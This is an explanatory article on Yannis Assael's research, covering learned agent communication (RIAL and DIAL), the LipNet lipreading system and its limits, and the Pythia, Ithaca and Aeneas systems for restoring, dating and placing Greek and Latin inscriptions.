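# Yannis Assael: AI for Ancient Texts and the Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of Gemini

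## Career and early research: communicating agents and lipreading

Yannis Assael is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His best-known system, Ithaca, proposes missing letters for damaged Greek inscriptions and estimates where and when people wrote them. He is also one of 27 listed authors of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models for abilities that could enable large-scale harm. Before both projects, he spent several years working on swinging pendulums, programs that invent their own signals, and lipreading. His lipreading system, LipNet, raised the question of how much a high score on one test indicates about performance elsewhere, which also applies to his later work.

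Assael graduated from the University of Macedonia in Greece in 2013 with an undergraduate degree in economics and computer science. His University of Macedonia profile, *Giannis Assael*, lists a master's in computer science at Oxford, where he won the Tony Hoare Prize in 2014, and a second master's, in machine learning, at Imperial College London in 2015. He returned to Oxford for a doctorate on a DeepMind scholarship, supervised by Nando de Freitas and Shimon Whiteson, according to the department's listing, *Yannis Assael*. His thesis, *Deep learning for communication* (2020), covers signalling between agents, lipreading and speech synthesis. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *Meet our alumni*, Assael recalls that investors noticed the lipreading work, and that the team formed a start-up called LipNet and soon joined Google DeepMind. His work on ancient texts grew out of lunches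 with a friend who was writing a doctorate in ancient history.

### Some machine-learning terms

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which its makers set by training it on examples instead of writing rules by hand. In each round of training, the network makes a prediction and the training software measures the error. The software then works backwards from the error to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each number to reduce the error. This works only if small changes in the numbers make small changes in the error. A hard switch between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, because its output either stays the same or jumps.

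When nobody can supply the correct answer for each step, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good outcomes. Later systems such as Ithaca and Gemini use a transformer, a neural network that weighs how much each part of its input matters to every other part.

Researchers measure a trained network on a test set, which is a group of examples kept out of training and used only for this purpose. For text, a common measure is the character error rate (CER), the number of edits needed to correct the predicted text divided by the length of the correct text. A system that outputs "pleas" for "please" needs one edit in six letters, a CER of 17%. Word error rate counts whole words in the same way, and it can exceed 100% when a system produces many words that nobody said. For tasks that call for a ranked list of guesses, top-k accuracy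 is how often the correct answer is among the model's k highest-ranked guesses. A correct answer in second place counts for top-3 accuracy but not for top-1.

### Control from pixels

*Data-Efficient Learning of Feedback Policies from Image Pixels using Deep Dynamical Models* (Assael, Schön and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller that learned to swing a simulated pendulum upright using only screenshots, with no access to its angle or speed. Each screenshot had 1,600 pixels. After a standard statistical method reduced these to 100 numbers, one network compressed them to two, which traced a ring as the pendulum turned and so could stand in for the angle. A second network predicted the next two numbers from the torque on the joint and the numbers for the current and previous images, since a single image cannot show speed. At each step, the controller used these predictions to search 15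 steps ahead for torques that would bring the numbers close to those of the target image, then applied the first torque and planned again. The single pendulum came within 10 degrees of upright in the first controlled trial. A double pendulum, with four numbers per image, took three trials and fewer than 4,000 images. Training the compression and prediction together seems to have made this work. An established method called PILCO solved both tasks when given the true angles and speeds, but learned nothing useful from the output of a compressor trained only to reproduce images.

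### Agents that work out their own code

At Oxford, Assael turned to communication. Suppose several programs, or agents, must cooperate, but each sees only part of the situation and they can exchange perhaps one bit per step, with no meaning assigned to it in advance. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) asked whether such agents could develop a shared code through training alone. This is difficult because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, training steers the sender away from a message that would have worked had the receiver understood it.

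Their more conventional method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more action. Each agent has a network that estimates the future reward for every action and every message, and the agent usually picks the action and message with the highest estimates. Each agent learns which message to send without receiving gradients from the others, even in a variant where all the agents use copies of the same network.

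Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) makes use of the fact that agents are often trained in one place, such as a simulator, where the experimenter can connect their networks directly. During training, the receiver's network gets the sender's message as a real number, and the gradient of the receiver's error passes back through the message to the sender. This gradient indicates how to change the message, whereas RIAL provides only a higher or lower reward. After training, the experimenter removes the connection, and the agents can communicate only through the narrow channel.

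A small game in the paper's appendix illustrates the difference. The sender and the receiver each hold a random bit, the receiver picks one of two actions, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on whether the two bits and the action add up to an even or an odd number. Until the agents share a code, every message leads to +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so RIAL's average correction for each message is zero, leaving nothing to learn from. DIAL's gradient depends on the receiver's own bit and action in each round, so its corrections don't cancel.

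That leaves the step from a real number to a bit. A real number can carry a great deal (0.31 for one thing, 0.32 for another), and a code of that kind falls apart on a one-bit channel. DIAL therefore treats the sender's output, *m*, differently in the two phases:

- In training, the receiver gets logistic(*m* + noise). The noise is random, with a standard deviation of 2 in most of the experiments, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
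- In use, the receiver gets 1 if *m* is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

When *m* = 0.4, noise of −1 gives the receiver logistic(−0.6), or 0.35, and noise of +1 gives it logistic(1.4), or 0.80. The noise makes the sum negative about 42% of the time, so the receiver can barely tell 0.4 from −0.4. When *m* = 6, the same two draws give 0.993 and 0.999, and the noise reverses the sign about once in 740 messages. The receiver's errors therefore push the sender's output far from zero in one direction or the other, and by the end of training the cut at zero loses very little. Foerster and colleagues observed that the outputs sat around the middle without noise but split into two groups when noise was added, and they found the noise essential for successful training.

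One test was an old riddle about a hundred prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch, which is their only way to communicate. That prisoner may announce that everyone has now been there. They all go free if this is true and die if it is false. The experiments used three or four prisoners, and even four agents have about 4 to the power 88,572 possible joint strategies. With three, every version of RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 rounds, and DIAL with a shared network was the fastest. In the three-agent strategy, the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had visited. With four, DIAL with a shared network again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

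The other two games used images of handwritten digits. In the first, each agent saw a coloured digit and could send only one bit, to report either the digit's colour or whether it was odd or even. Reporting odd or even earned a larger reward. RIAL wavered between poor codes, and DIAL did far better. In the second, each agent had to name its partner's digit after receiving four one-bit messages, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits. DIAL learned a working binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn.

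These are toy problems, and DIAL assumes that the channel is always open and that the agents know where it is. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze, one agent knows the right exit and another needs it, but messages get through only from working phone booths. The agents first learn to find places where one agent's actions can change what the other observes, then use a modified DIAL to agree on a code. Foerster and Whiteson worked on both DIAL and this paper. Lo and colleagues also cite related work by other teams, including CommNet, which averages messages so that the number of agents can vary, and later methods that learn when to send a message and to whom.

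### LipNet

Lipreading is hard because many sounds look alike. The consonants p, b and m all begin with closed lips, and the differences between them aren't visible. Lipreaders need context to tell them apart, which is a reason to work on whole sentences. Most earlier neural networks for lipreading classified single words or phrases. Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016) built *LipNet*, which they believed was the first to turn video into full sentences with all its parts trained together.

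The input is a three-second silent clip of 75 frames, each cropped to the mouth. Three layers of filters scan the frames across both space and time, so they can detect movement as well as shape. Two more layers then pass information forward and backward through the clip. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every letter, the space between words, and a "blank" that means no new letter.

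The training data gives the sentence but need not label each frame with a letter. The training loss, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of every way of spreading the letters over the frames. A sequence is converted to text by merging repeated letters and then deleting blanks. With three frames, and an underscore for the blank, five sequences give the word "am": aam, amm, _am, a_m and am_. Suppose the network's probabilities are 0.8 for *a* and 0.2 for blank in the first frame; 0.3 for *a*, 0.3 for *m* and 0.4 for blank in the second; and 0.7 for *m* and 0.3 for blank in the third. The five sequences then have probabilities of 0.168, 0.168, 0.042, 0.224 and 0.072, which add up to 0.674. Training increases this sum, regardless of which sequence contributes most.

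The team used GRID, a dataset of videos in which 34 people each speak 1,000 sentences. Every sentence has the same six slots: command, colour, preposition, letter, digit and adverb, as in "place red at C zero again". Four of the slots have four possible words each, the letter slot has 25 and the digit slot has ten, which gives 51 words and 64,000 possible sentences. Someone who knew the pattern and guessed without watching the video would get about 19% of the words right.

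LipNet's word error rate was 4.8% on speakers who also appeared in training and 11.4% on four speakers it had never seen. (Press reports from November 2016 give an accuracy of 93.4%, an earlier figure than the 95.2% in the December revision.) The filters across time reduced errors, as a version that looked at each frame separately had an error rate of 26.7% on new speakers. Three hearing-impaired students who could lipread also watched ten minutes of example videos and then transcribed 300 clips. Their error rates were 57.3%, 50.4% and 35.5%, an average of 47.7%. The fairest comparison is with LipNet's 11.4%, since the speakers were new to both, but three people is a small sample, and LipNet had trained on about 24 hours of GRID video.

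### How much LipNet solved

Within days, Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, called the result promising but "not really groundbreaking", because the model could read lips only when people spoke "a meaningless list of words" in a fixed order, as the BBC's *AI that lip-reads 'better than humans'* reported. *Can DNNs learn to lipread full sentences?* (2018) similarly notes that a model on GRID can rely heavily on the sentences' predictable structure. The team did not really dispute this. In the Oxford Science Blog's *Could this Oxford-developed software help solve the tricky problem of lip-reading?*, Shillingford told Stuart Gillespie that LipNet did so well because of the fixed grammar and small vocabulary, but that there were "no signs" it would do badly with more varied data. De Freitas argued on Twitter that the right data did not exist yet and that the method would cope once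 it did, according to Quartz's *Oxford University's lip-reading AI is more accurate than humans*. *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (2016), by another research team, agreed that the method, with suitable changes, should extend to general sentences.

Assael later made a much stronger claim in an alumni interview for the University of Oxford, saying that the research "solved Audio-Visual Speech Recognition for the first time" and surpassed professionals. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, since LipNet used no sound and Assael and colleagues named a combined audio and video system as future work. The human baseline was three students, not professionals. The thesis abstract claims more narrowly that the work was the first to solve sentence-level lipreading with networks trained end to end. Even that is true only if GRID sentences are taken to represent sentences in general.

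The same group soon tested this optimism in *Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition* (Shillingford, Assael and colleagues, 2018), collecting 3,886 hours of YouTube clips with a vocabulary of 127,055 words and training LipNet's design on them. Its word error rate was 93.0%, or 89.8% when it predicted sounds instead of letters, so the optimism about LipNet itself was wrong. The general approach held up better, because a new system reached 40.9% on the same data. This system was about seven times LipNet's size and also predicted sounds, which a separate language model turned into words. The work was split this way because "fair" and "fare" sound the same, and a network that chooses letters independently for each frame cannot favour both spellings without also favouring mixtures such as "farr".

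Professional lipreaders had word error rates of 92.9% on these clips, and 86.4% on longer clips where they also saw the video's title, its category and the first six words. This time the system beat professionals on open vocabulary, though its error rate was still 40.9%. The clips were also favourable, since only about 2% of the candidates passed the filters, which required a sharp picture and a face turned no more than 30 degrees from the camera.

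Since then lipreading has improved a great deal on some material and hardly at all on other material. On LRS3, a standard test made from TED talks, the 2018 system had a word error rate of 55.1%, and the best models are now below 17%, according to *The Lipreading Gap* (2026). Jain and Harte (2026), in *AVSRBench*, ran three leading systems on a wider range of video, with the sound off:

| Word error rate, video only | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
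|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks (LRS3) | 19.1% | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| GRID | 66.5% | 83.8% | 116.4% |
| GRID-style sentences, speaker hears loud noise, front view | 64.9% | 87.1% | 111.0% |
| Same recordings, side view | 92.5% | 102.5% | 180.6% |
| Zoom conversation | 110.1% | 92.5% | 311.5% |

The GRID row matters most for assessing LipNet. *NAVIR* (2026) reports that systems trained on GRID have since reduced the error rate on it to 2.3%, yet strong general lipreading systems that have never seen its unusual short sentences get most of the words wrong. A low error rate on GRID evidently reflects knowledge of GRID at least as much as skill at reading lips. *The Lipreading Gap* supports this, finding that human accuracy depends much more than the models' accuracy on how visible a sound is on the lips.

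Speech recognition from sound and video together is also not a solved problem. The best systems have error rates below 1% on TED talks, but on Zoom conversation Jain and Harte measured an error rate of 26.4% for Auto-AVSR, slightly worse than its 25.4% from sound alone.

### The surveillance worry

LipNet also made people think of surveillance cameras that could read lips. The Register's *Is that you, HAL?* (2016) opened with the prospect of more advanced AI surveillance, then explained how limited the dataset was. The team had contributed to this impression by listing "covert conversations" among the possible uses in the version of the paper that reporters read. The phrase may only have meant talking without being overheard, and the team replaced it with "security" in the December revision.

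Assael told The Verge in *Can deep learning help solve lip reading?* (2016) that using lipreading software for surveillance was "technically impossible or at least very, very difficult". The camera has to see the tongue, so the video must be frontal and well lit, and security cameras usually record too few frames per second. He added that anyone with a good enough camera in front of the speaker probably has a directional microphone as well. The University of Oxford's *LipNet AI takes lip reading into the future* makes the more guarded claim that LipNet is unsuitable for surveillance "in its current form".

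The technical part of this reply still holds fairly well for ordinary security cameras. In the 2026 tests, Auto-AVSR's error rate rose from 64.9% to 92.5% when the speaker was seen fully from the side, and all three systems failed on casual speech even from the front. The reply holds less well for a person who speaks clearly towards a good camera. In the same study, turning the head 30 degrees raised the error rate by less than three percentage points, and Auto-AVSR's error rate was about 26% for professionally trained speakers, compared with 46% for ordinary volunteers. The argument about the microphone was always weaker, because it does not cover footage recorded without sound or a speaker behind glass.

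## Pythia and Ithaca: restoring, dating and placing Greek inscriptions

As in lipreading, the visible evidence in a damaged inscription fits several texts, and the reader has to use context to choose between them. Assael's first system for inscriptions, Pythia (2019), only proposed missing letters. Ithaca followed in 2022.

### What epigraphers do

Epigraphy is the study of texts inscribed on stone, pottery, metal and other durable materials. Thousands of Greek inscriptions survive, but many are broken or worn. Restoration means proposing the missing letters, and attribution means estimating where or when someone wrote the text. Both are difficult. People have moved or trafficked some stones far from their original sites, and radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone. If the text names no datable person or event, epigraphers rely on dialect, wording and letter shapes, which can leave a very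 wide date range.

Much of the work is finding parallels, which are inscriptions similar to the damaged one in wording, function or setting. Scholars rely on memory or search databases for strings of letters, but a small difference in the query can make them miss a relevant text.

The historian Harold Mattingly discusses a typical case in *Methodology in Fifth-Century Attic Epigraphy*. A broken Athenian decree invites guests to the town hall for "the … time", and most of the adjective is missing. The masons cut the letters on a grid, so every line has the same number. One editor, Pritchett, assumed 35 letters to a line and restored "customary". Another, Meritt, assumed 32 and restored "stated", which is shorter in Greek. Pritchett's only parallel was a treaty between Athens and the Sicilian city of Egesta, where "customary" survives on the stone. Most editors preferred Pritchett's version.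 Mattingly then used the shared phrase to argue that the two texts were close in date, so the treaty's date rests partly on letters that a modern editor supplied on a different stone.

### Pythia

*Restoring ancient text using deep learning* (2019) described Pythia as the first neural network to restore ancient texts. Assael, Sommerschield and Prag trained it on about 35,000 inscriptions from the Packard Humanities Institute database, the largest digital collection of Greek inscriptions. To test it, they hid between one and ten letters in surviving text. Pythia's character error rate was 30.1%, compared with 57.3% for two Oxford doctoral students with epigraphic training, who could search the training texts for parallels. The students averaged about 50 restorations in two hours. Pythia's 20 best guesses included the right answer 73.5% of the time. The researchers also hid most of a name,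 Apollodorou, that appeared elsewhere in the same text, and Pythia restored it correctly. When they changed the visible name to Artemidorou, Pythia's answer changed to match, so it was evidently using the context.

### How Ithaca works

Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, started from the 178,551 transcriptions in PHI. They removed duplicates and texts under 50 characters, which left 78,608 inscriptions. They also wrote rules to turn dates such as "late 7th/6th" or "bef. 64 AD" into ranges of years. They kept the letters that earlier editors had restored so that they had more text to train on.

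Ithaca takes in up to 768 characters at a time. For each position, it receives three lists of numbers, which represent the letter, the word containing it, and the position itself. Whole words carry more context than letters, but when a word is too damaged to identify, Ithaca uses a general "unknown" entry for it and still has the surviving letters.

These numbers pass through eight transformer blocks, which produce a list of 2,048 numbers for each position. Three small networks turn these lists into answers:

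- For each missing letter, one network takes the list at that position and gives a probability to every possible character.
- Another gives a probability to each of 84 regions of the ancient world, using the list for a start marker placed before the text.
- The last uses the same start marker to give a probability to each of the 160 decades between 800 BC and AD 800.

To restore a longer gap, Ithaca first fills in the letter it predicts with the highest probability, then uses that letter as context for the next. It keeps the 100 most promising versions as it goes and shows the user the best 20 with their probabilities. For one gap in an Athenian decree, the top suggestion, "alliance", was correct. The others included "assembly", which is also common in such decrees.

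During training, the software hides up to half of a text, deletes some words and swaps some sentences, so that Ithaca meets many kinds of damage. It then adds up the errors on four tasks:

L = 3 × L(restoration) + 2 × L(region) + 1.25 × L(date) + 0.01 × L(sentence order)

The fourth task, predicting whether one sentence really follows another, is included only to improve Ithaca's use of context. An error on a missing letter counts 300 times as much as an equal error on sentence order. The team found these weights with an automated search. For letters and regions, the error is essentially minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30.

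Dates need a different treatment because the right answer is usually a range. If historians date a text to 300–250 BC, the target is five decades at 20% each. If they date it to 305 BC, the target is a single decade at 100%. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is the sum of target × ln(target ÷ prediction) over the decades. For the five-decade target, if Ithaca gives each of the five decades 10% and scatters the other half of its probability elsewhere, the error is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10), or 0.69. If it gives one of the five decades 96% and the other four 1% each, the error is 2.08, three times as large, even though the whole prediction is within the historians' range. Training therefore pushes Ithaca to reproduce the historians' uncertainty. It can still be more precise than they were about a particular stone, presumably because similar texts have narrower dates.

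### The test

The team held out 7,811 inscriptions and again hid spans of one to ten characters. Two historians restored a subset, first without Ithaca and then with its 20 suggestions.

| Restoration | CER | Top-1 accuracy | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 59.6% | 25.3% | – |
| Pythia | 47.0% | 32.6% | 53.9% |
| Ithaca | 26.3% | 61.8% | 78.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca | 18.3% | 71.7% | – |

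Pythia's CER here can't be compared with its much lower 2019 figure, because the team rebuilt Pythia for this test and changed both the dataset and the way of averaging. The historians' improvement is the most interesting result. If their subset was typical and they chose only from the list, they picked the right answer about nine times in ten when the list included it. Assael later built on this result with Aeneas, a successor to Ithaca.

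I would not read the table as a contest between Ithaca and the profession, though.

 

The historians were two graduate students with seven years of training. Assael and colleagues describe them as better than the average ancient historian but not as good as the few established specialists. They had two hours for 50 restorations, or under two and a half minutes each. The gaps were also artificial, and everyone knew exactly how many characters were missing. A real break has a shape and a position on an object, and its length may be unknown.

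Ithaca's first choice of region was right 70.8% of the time, and the right region was in its top three 82.1% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from local formulas. The words most associated with correct answers came mainly from Delphi, where over a thousand surviving inscriptions record the freeing of slaves in stock legal phrases. A short epitaph with no such phrases is presumably much harder to place.

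Ithaca's dates were off by 29.3 years on average but by a median of 3, because most errors were small and a minority were very large. The measure is lenient, especially when historians give a wide range. The error is the distance from the average of Ithaca's predicted dates to the nearest edge of the historians' range, or zero if the average falls inside it. For a text dated 300–250 BC, a prediction of 273 BC counts as no error and one of 240 BC as an error of 10 years. No historian attempted the full task for comparison. Five annotators tried to date and place texts from personal names alone. They were off by 144.4 years on average and got 21.2% of regions right, but epigraphers normally use names alongside other clues.

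### The disputed Athenian decrees

The team also tried Ithaca on an ongoing dispute. In the fifth century BC, Athens turned an alliance of Greek cities into an empire, and a group of decrees carved in stone is central to how historians understand the change. Historians traditionally dated these decrees by the letter sigma, which masons cut first with three strokes and later with four. By this rule, no Athenian public document with a three-stroke sigma was later than 446/5 BC. (Athenian years began in summer, so each spans two of ours.) Mattingly argued for decades that many of these decrees belonged to the 420s.

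The Egesta treaty became the crucial case because it has the three-stroke sigma and scholars had long dated it to 458/7 BC. In 1990 a team examined the stone with photo-enhancement and a laser, and read the name of the official for 418/7 BC. Most scholars accepted this reading, but Mattingly acknowledges that Alan Henry maintained that only the last two letters of the name could be read securely.

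The disputed decrees still had their early dates in PHI. Assael and colleagues removed them from the data, retrained Ithaca and used it to date them. Its average prediction was 421 BC, and none was earlier than 433 BC. On average, its dates were 5 years from the ones recent scholars had proposed, while PHI's were 27 years away. Kleinias' decree, on collecting tribute from the cities, dates to 448/7 BC by the sigma rule and 425/4 according to recent scholarship, and Ithaca dated it to 424. For the decree recording an oath of loyalty by the city of Chalkis, the corresponding dates are 446/5 and 424/3, and Ithaca's was 420.

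This is a good experiment, and Ithaca works from transcriptions, so it could not have used the shape of the sigma. But the later dates are not all settled. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about tribute of Delian League ("Kleinias' decree")* gives "425/4 BC or a little later", but the date of the Chalkis decree is disputed. Sosin (2014) cites one historian who placed the Chalkis settlement in 446/5 and another who called 446 BC "almost universally agreed" for the decree. Mattingly doesn't group it with the three-stroke texts, describing its lettering as mainly developed. He argues for 424/3 on other grounds, including that Athens had just raised the tribute it demanded from Chalkis from three talents to ten. Counting Ithaca's date of 420 BC for the decree as nearly correct assumes that Mattingly was right.

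Removing the decrees was necessary, but it may also have pushed Ithaca's answers later. They were examples of imperial decrees with early dates, and without them Ithaca had less basis for dating similar texts early. Its evidence is also not entirely new in kind, since Mattingly too had compared the decrees' wording with that of dated texts. But Ithaca's comparison covered the whole collection and was not made by a participant in the debate, so it gives the later dates some further support. Physical evidence is more independent. Examples include the laser work and a 2014 study by Stephen Tracy, listed by Lambert in *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire*, which moved some of the decrees later on the basis of their lettering.

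### The circularity objection

Ithaca's training data consists partly of scholars' conclusions, including the dates of the inscriptions and many letters that editors restored. Epigraphers have long warned against "history from square brackets", which means treating an editor's restoration, printed in square brackets, as if it were on the stone. A network trained on such text could repeat old guesses that historians then mistake for new evidence.

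Assael and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that it would hold only if Ithaca were presented as giving a single objectively true answer, whereas it offers suggestions for a scholar to judge. Experts have accepted the restorations in the data as plausible, and Ithaca is supposed to produce plausible restorations. Scholars dated the inscriptions using archaeology and the form of the stone as well as the text, so a system that links those dates to wording alone can add something. They conclude that Ithaca is "no more or less circular in its reasoning than any other scholar".

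The reply works when Ithaca is used as a source of ideas, since a historian who wants 20 candidates for a gap loses little if some of them repeat earlier editors' restorations. It works less well when Ithaca is used to check those restorations. A scholar who finds a parallel can look at the edition, see from the brackets that an editor supplied the key word, and discount it, as Meritt could have done with Pritchett's "customary". Ithaca's training text has no brackets, and its display highlights the influential letters in the damaged text but not the inscriptions that led to the suggestion. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, point out that for the roughly 80% of the collection used in training, any alternative Ithaca offers to an earlier restoration is conditioned by that restoration.

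The argument about assistive tools also doesn't address a problem with the scores. A date counts as correct when it agrees with the historians, so an error that Ithaca shares with them raises its score. Retraining without the disputed texts, as the team did for the Athenian decrees, is a much better answer, but it still leaves in any texts that scholars dated by comparison with the disputed ones.

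### Greek restoration since Ithaca

Ithaca is no longer the best system for restoring Greek. In *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, Cullhed (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model from Meta, on texts with notes such as "[6 letters missing]" in place of the gaps. Using the same division of the data as Ithaca, the new model had a character error rate of 21.8% on a shared set of test inscriptions, against Ithaca's 27.0%. The new model also ignored spaces, which suits ancient texts written without them. Ithaca remained better at placing and dating inscriptions. It identified the correct region for 69.0% of them, against 65.0% for the new model, and its average dating error was 48.3 years, against 55.7.

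Stoicheia, from August 2026, is a bigger step. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland first trained it on about 361 million words of Greek, then on inscriptions and papyri. It handles letters separately from accents, punctuation and word breaks, most of which modern editors added. In their test on 3,000 gaps from Ithaca's own test inscriptions, it cut the CER by 37%. They also used six inscriptions that scholars had edited too recently for any of the systems to have trained on them:

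| | Ithaca's test inscriptions: CER | Top-1 | Six newly edited inscriptions: CER | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca | 24.6% | 63.0% | 36.5% | 48.4% |
| Cullhed's Llama model | – | – | 34.2% | 51.3% |
| Stoicheia | 15.5% | 74.5% | 23.5% | 64.4% |

Both Ithaca and Stoicheia did much worse on the new inscriptions, although six texts are too few to say why. Stoicheia's general training in Greek mattered, because a version without it did worse than Ithaca on these texts. In 2019, by contrast, Assael and colleagues found that adding literary Greek to a simple language model's training data raised its character error rate on inscriptions from 52.7% to 65.0%. General Greek seems to help when a model learns it before specialising in inscriptions, rather than learning both together.

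Stoicheia also partly addresses circularity. Its makers trained ten versions, each on a different subset of at most nine-tenths of the documents, so that for any inscription a scholar can choose a version that was not trained on it. That version may still have been trained on other texts whose editors relied on the inscription.

Stoicheia was still tested on gaps of known length. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can count the missing letters where a stone has broken off at the edge, and that handwriting on papyrus varies too much in width. Their system, released in September 2026, adapts a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, where half the team works. It reads the text on both sides of a gap and writes until it reaches a natural stop, with or without a hint about the length. Knowing the length helps but isn't essential. On one collection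 of papyri, the system's top-1 accuracy fell from 43.2% with the exact length to 33.2% with no hint.

McGovern and colleagues also argue that earlier tests made older systems look better than they were by including too many gaps of one to three letters, which experts can fill unaided. This criticism is not quite fair to the Ithaca paper, which scored each length from one to ten letters separately and weighted them equally. Their argument about longer gaps is stronger. With lengths from 1 to 20 letters weighted equally, the right answer was in Apollo Restore's top 20 for 39.3% of gaps in inscriptions, compared with 24.1% for Ithaca, even though both systems were given the exact length.

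They also tested real gaps as well as artificial ones. On the real gaps, Apollo Restore's first choice matched the published restoration 47.8% of the time and Ithaca's 19.4%. In a blind comparison on inscriptions, experts preferred Apollo Restore's suggestions in 57.6% of judgements and Ithaca's in 28.3%. Where Apollo Restore disagreed with the published edition of an inscription, experts favoured the editor 56.3% of the time and the model 19.8%. Some of the paper's figures are provisional, and neither team tested the other's system, so it is unclear whether Apollo Restore or Stoicheia is better. Both papers cover restoration but not dating or placing, the tasks on which Ithaca had still beaten Cullhed's model.

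## Aeneas and the case for historians working with AI

Historians who used Ithaca restored more text correctly than they or the system did alone, but Ithaca did not show them which inscriptions its suggestions were based on. Aeneas, which Google DeepMind released for Latin in July 2025, also gives historians a ranked list of similar inscriptions. Assael led the project with the historian Thea Sommerschield, who had worked with him on Pythia and Ithaca. The team published its results in *Nature*, but the rest of this section relies on DeepMind's announcement, press reports and later studies rather than that paper.

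### How Aeneas works

The team merged three databases into one collection of over 176,000 Latin inscriptions (Google DeepMind, *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past*, 2025). Most of the texts are short. The collection has about 16 million characters (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, 2026), or roughly 90 per inscription. People find around 1,500 more Latin inscriptions every year (Shaw, *The mysteries of Roman inscriptions are being solved*, 2025).

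A transformer reads an inscription character by character and turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. DeepMind calls this a "historical fingerprint" because it reflects the text's content, language, date and place of origin. Inscriptions that are alike in these respects have similar lists. To find parallels, the software looks for the lists closest to that of the new text, and it can find them even when the spelling or phrasing differs.

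DeepMind's plots show these fingerprints clustering by date far more clearly than those of a general language model trained on Latin. This helps find texts from the right period, but it also means the parallels are not independent evidence for the date Aeneas predicts. If the fingerprint places an inscription in the second century, the closest matches will tend to be second-century texts, even if that date is wrong.

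Separate networks predict the missing letters, the date and the province. DeepMind's description of the design suggests that the parallels are texts with similar fingerprints, which need not be the ones that most influenced a prediction. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist That Can Date and Decode Ancient Latin* instead describes them as the examples that Aeneas used to reach its results. In either case, a historian can look them up and judge them.

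Aeneas can also restore a gap of unknown length. Zhang and colleagues explain that the user types one hyphen for each missing letter, or a single hash sign if the number is unknown. One of their examples, a medieval deed, shows why the number matters. It contains the Latin for "our", then a gap, then the ending *-bus*. The missing letters could be *heredi* (heirs), *fratri* (brothers) or *successori* (successors). Knowing that six letters are missing rules out *successori* but leaves both *fratri* and the correct answer, *heredi*.

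### What the scores mean

For gaps of up to ten letters, the correct restoration was among Aeneas's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time, or 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas identified the correct province, out of 62, in 72% of cases, and its dates were on average 13 years from the historians' ranges.

Shaw describes the dating result as "a 13-year time frame", which would be much more precise than the actual result. As with Ithaca, the error is only the distance to the historians' range, which can be wide. Accuracy also varies between periods and regions, which the average doesn't show. Evans (2025) points out in *AI for the ancient world* that Aeneas does better on material from around the period with the most inscriptions and the most accurate dates.

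DeepMind attributes the province score partly to images, which Aeneas uses only to judge where an inscription came from. But 5% of the inscriptions in the collection had an image, according to The Debrief. If the test inscriptions were typical, images can have affected only about one answer in 20, and Aeneas judged the rest from text alone. The public version did not accept images when The Debrief tried it.

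### The study with 23 historians

DeepMind invited 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions to restore, date and place texts from a set of 60. They worked alone first, then with either Aeneas's parallels or both the parallels and its predictions. This design improved on the Ithaca test, where historians saw only suggested restorations, because it could show the separate effect of the parallels. Evans says the participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit.

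The historians found the parallels useful starting points for research in 90% of cases, and their confidence in the main tasks rose by 44%. One participant told DeepMind that the parallels had "completely changed my perception of the inscription". Historians using Aeneas were better at restoring and placing texts than either historians or Aeneas alone.

The results for dating were different. Historians working alone were off by 31 years on average, historians with the parallels by 14, and Aeneas alone by 13. BBC News' *Gaps in our knowledge of ancient Rome could be filled by AI* reports that the pairing beat both sides working alone, without limiting this to restoration and place, but the dating figures do not support such a broad claim. A one-year difference on 60 inscriptions is too small to show that historians made the dates worse, but there is no sign that they made them better. One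 likely reason is that the parallels already pointed to the date Aeneas would have given, and the historians followed them. The 14-year figure is for parallels only, so it does not show how well historians date a text when they also see Aeneas's prediction.

Some of the historians' improvement may also have come from taking a second look, if they returned to the same inscriptions with Aeneas's help. A comparison group that took its second look with ordinary databases would separate the effect of Aeneas from the effect of looking again. This concern is less serious for dating, where the error fell by more than half, than it would be if the gain were small.

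The rise in confidence is harder to interpret than the accuracy results. Suppose a historian is 50% sure of a restoration, and Aeneas raises this by 44%, to 72%. The historian is better off only if about 72% of such restorations are right. Since accuracy rose too, at least some of the extra confidence was probably justified. But we can't tell from an average whether the historians also became more confident about the inscriptions that Aeneas got wrong, where a persuasive list of parallels could do harm.

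### The *Res Gestae*

The team's best-known example is the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, which survives on the walls of a temple in Ankara. Historians disagree about whether the text dates from his lifetime or from after his death in AD 14. Aeneas's date predictions had a small peak at 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20, matching the two main views.

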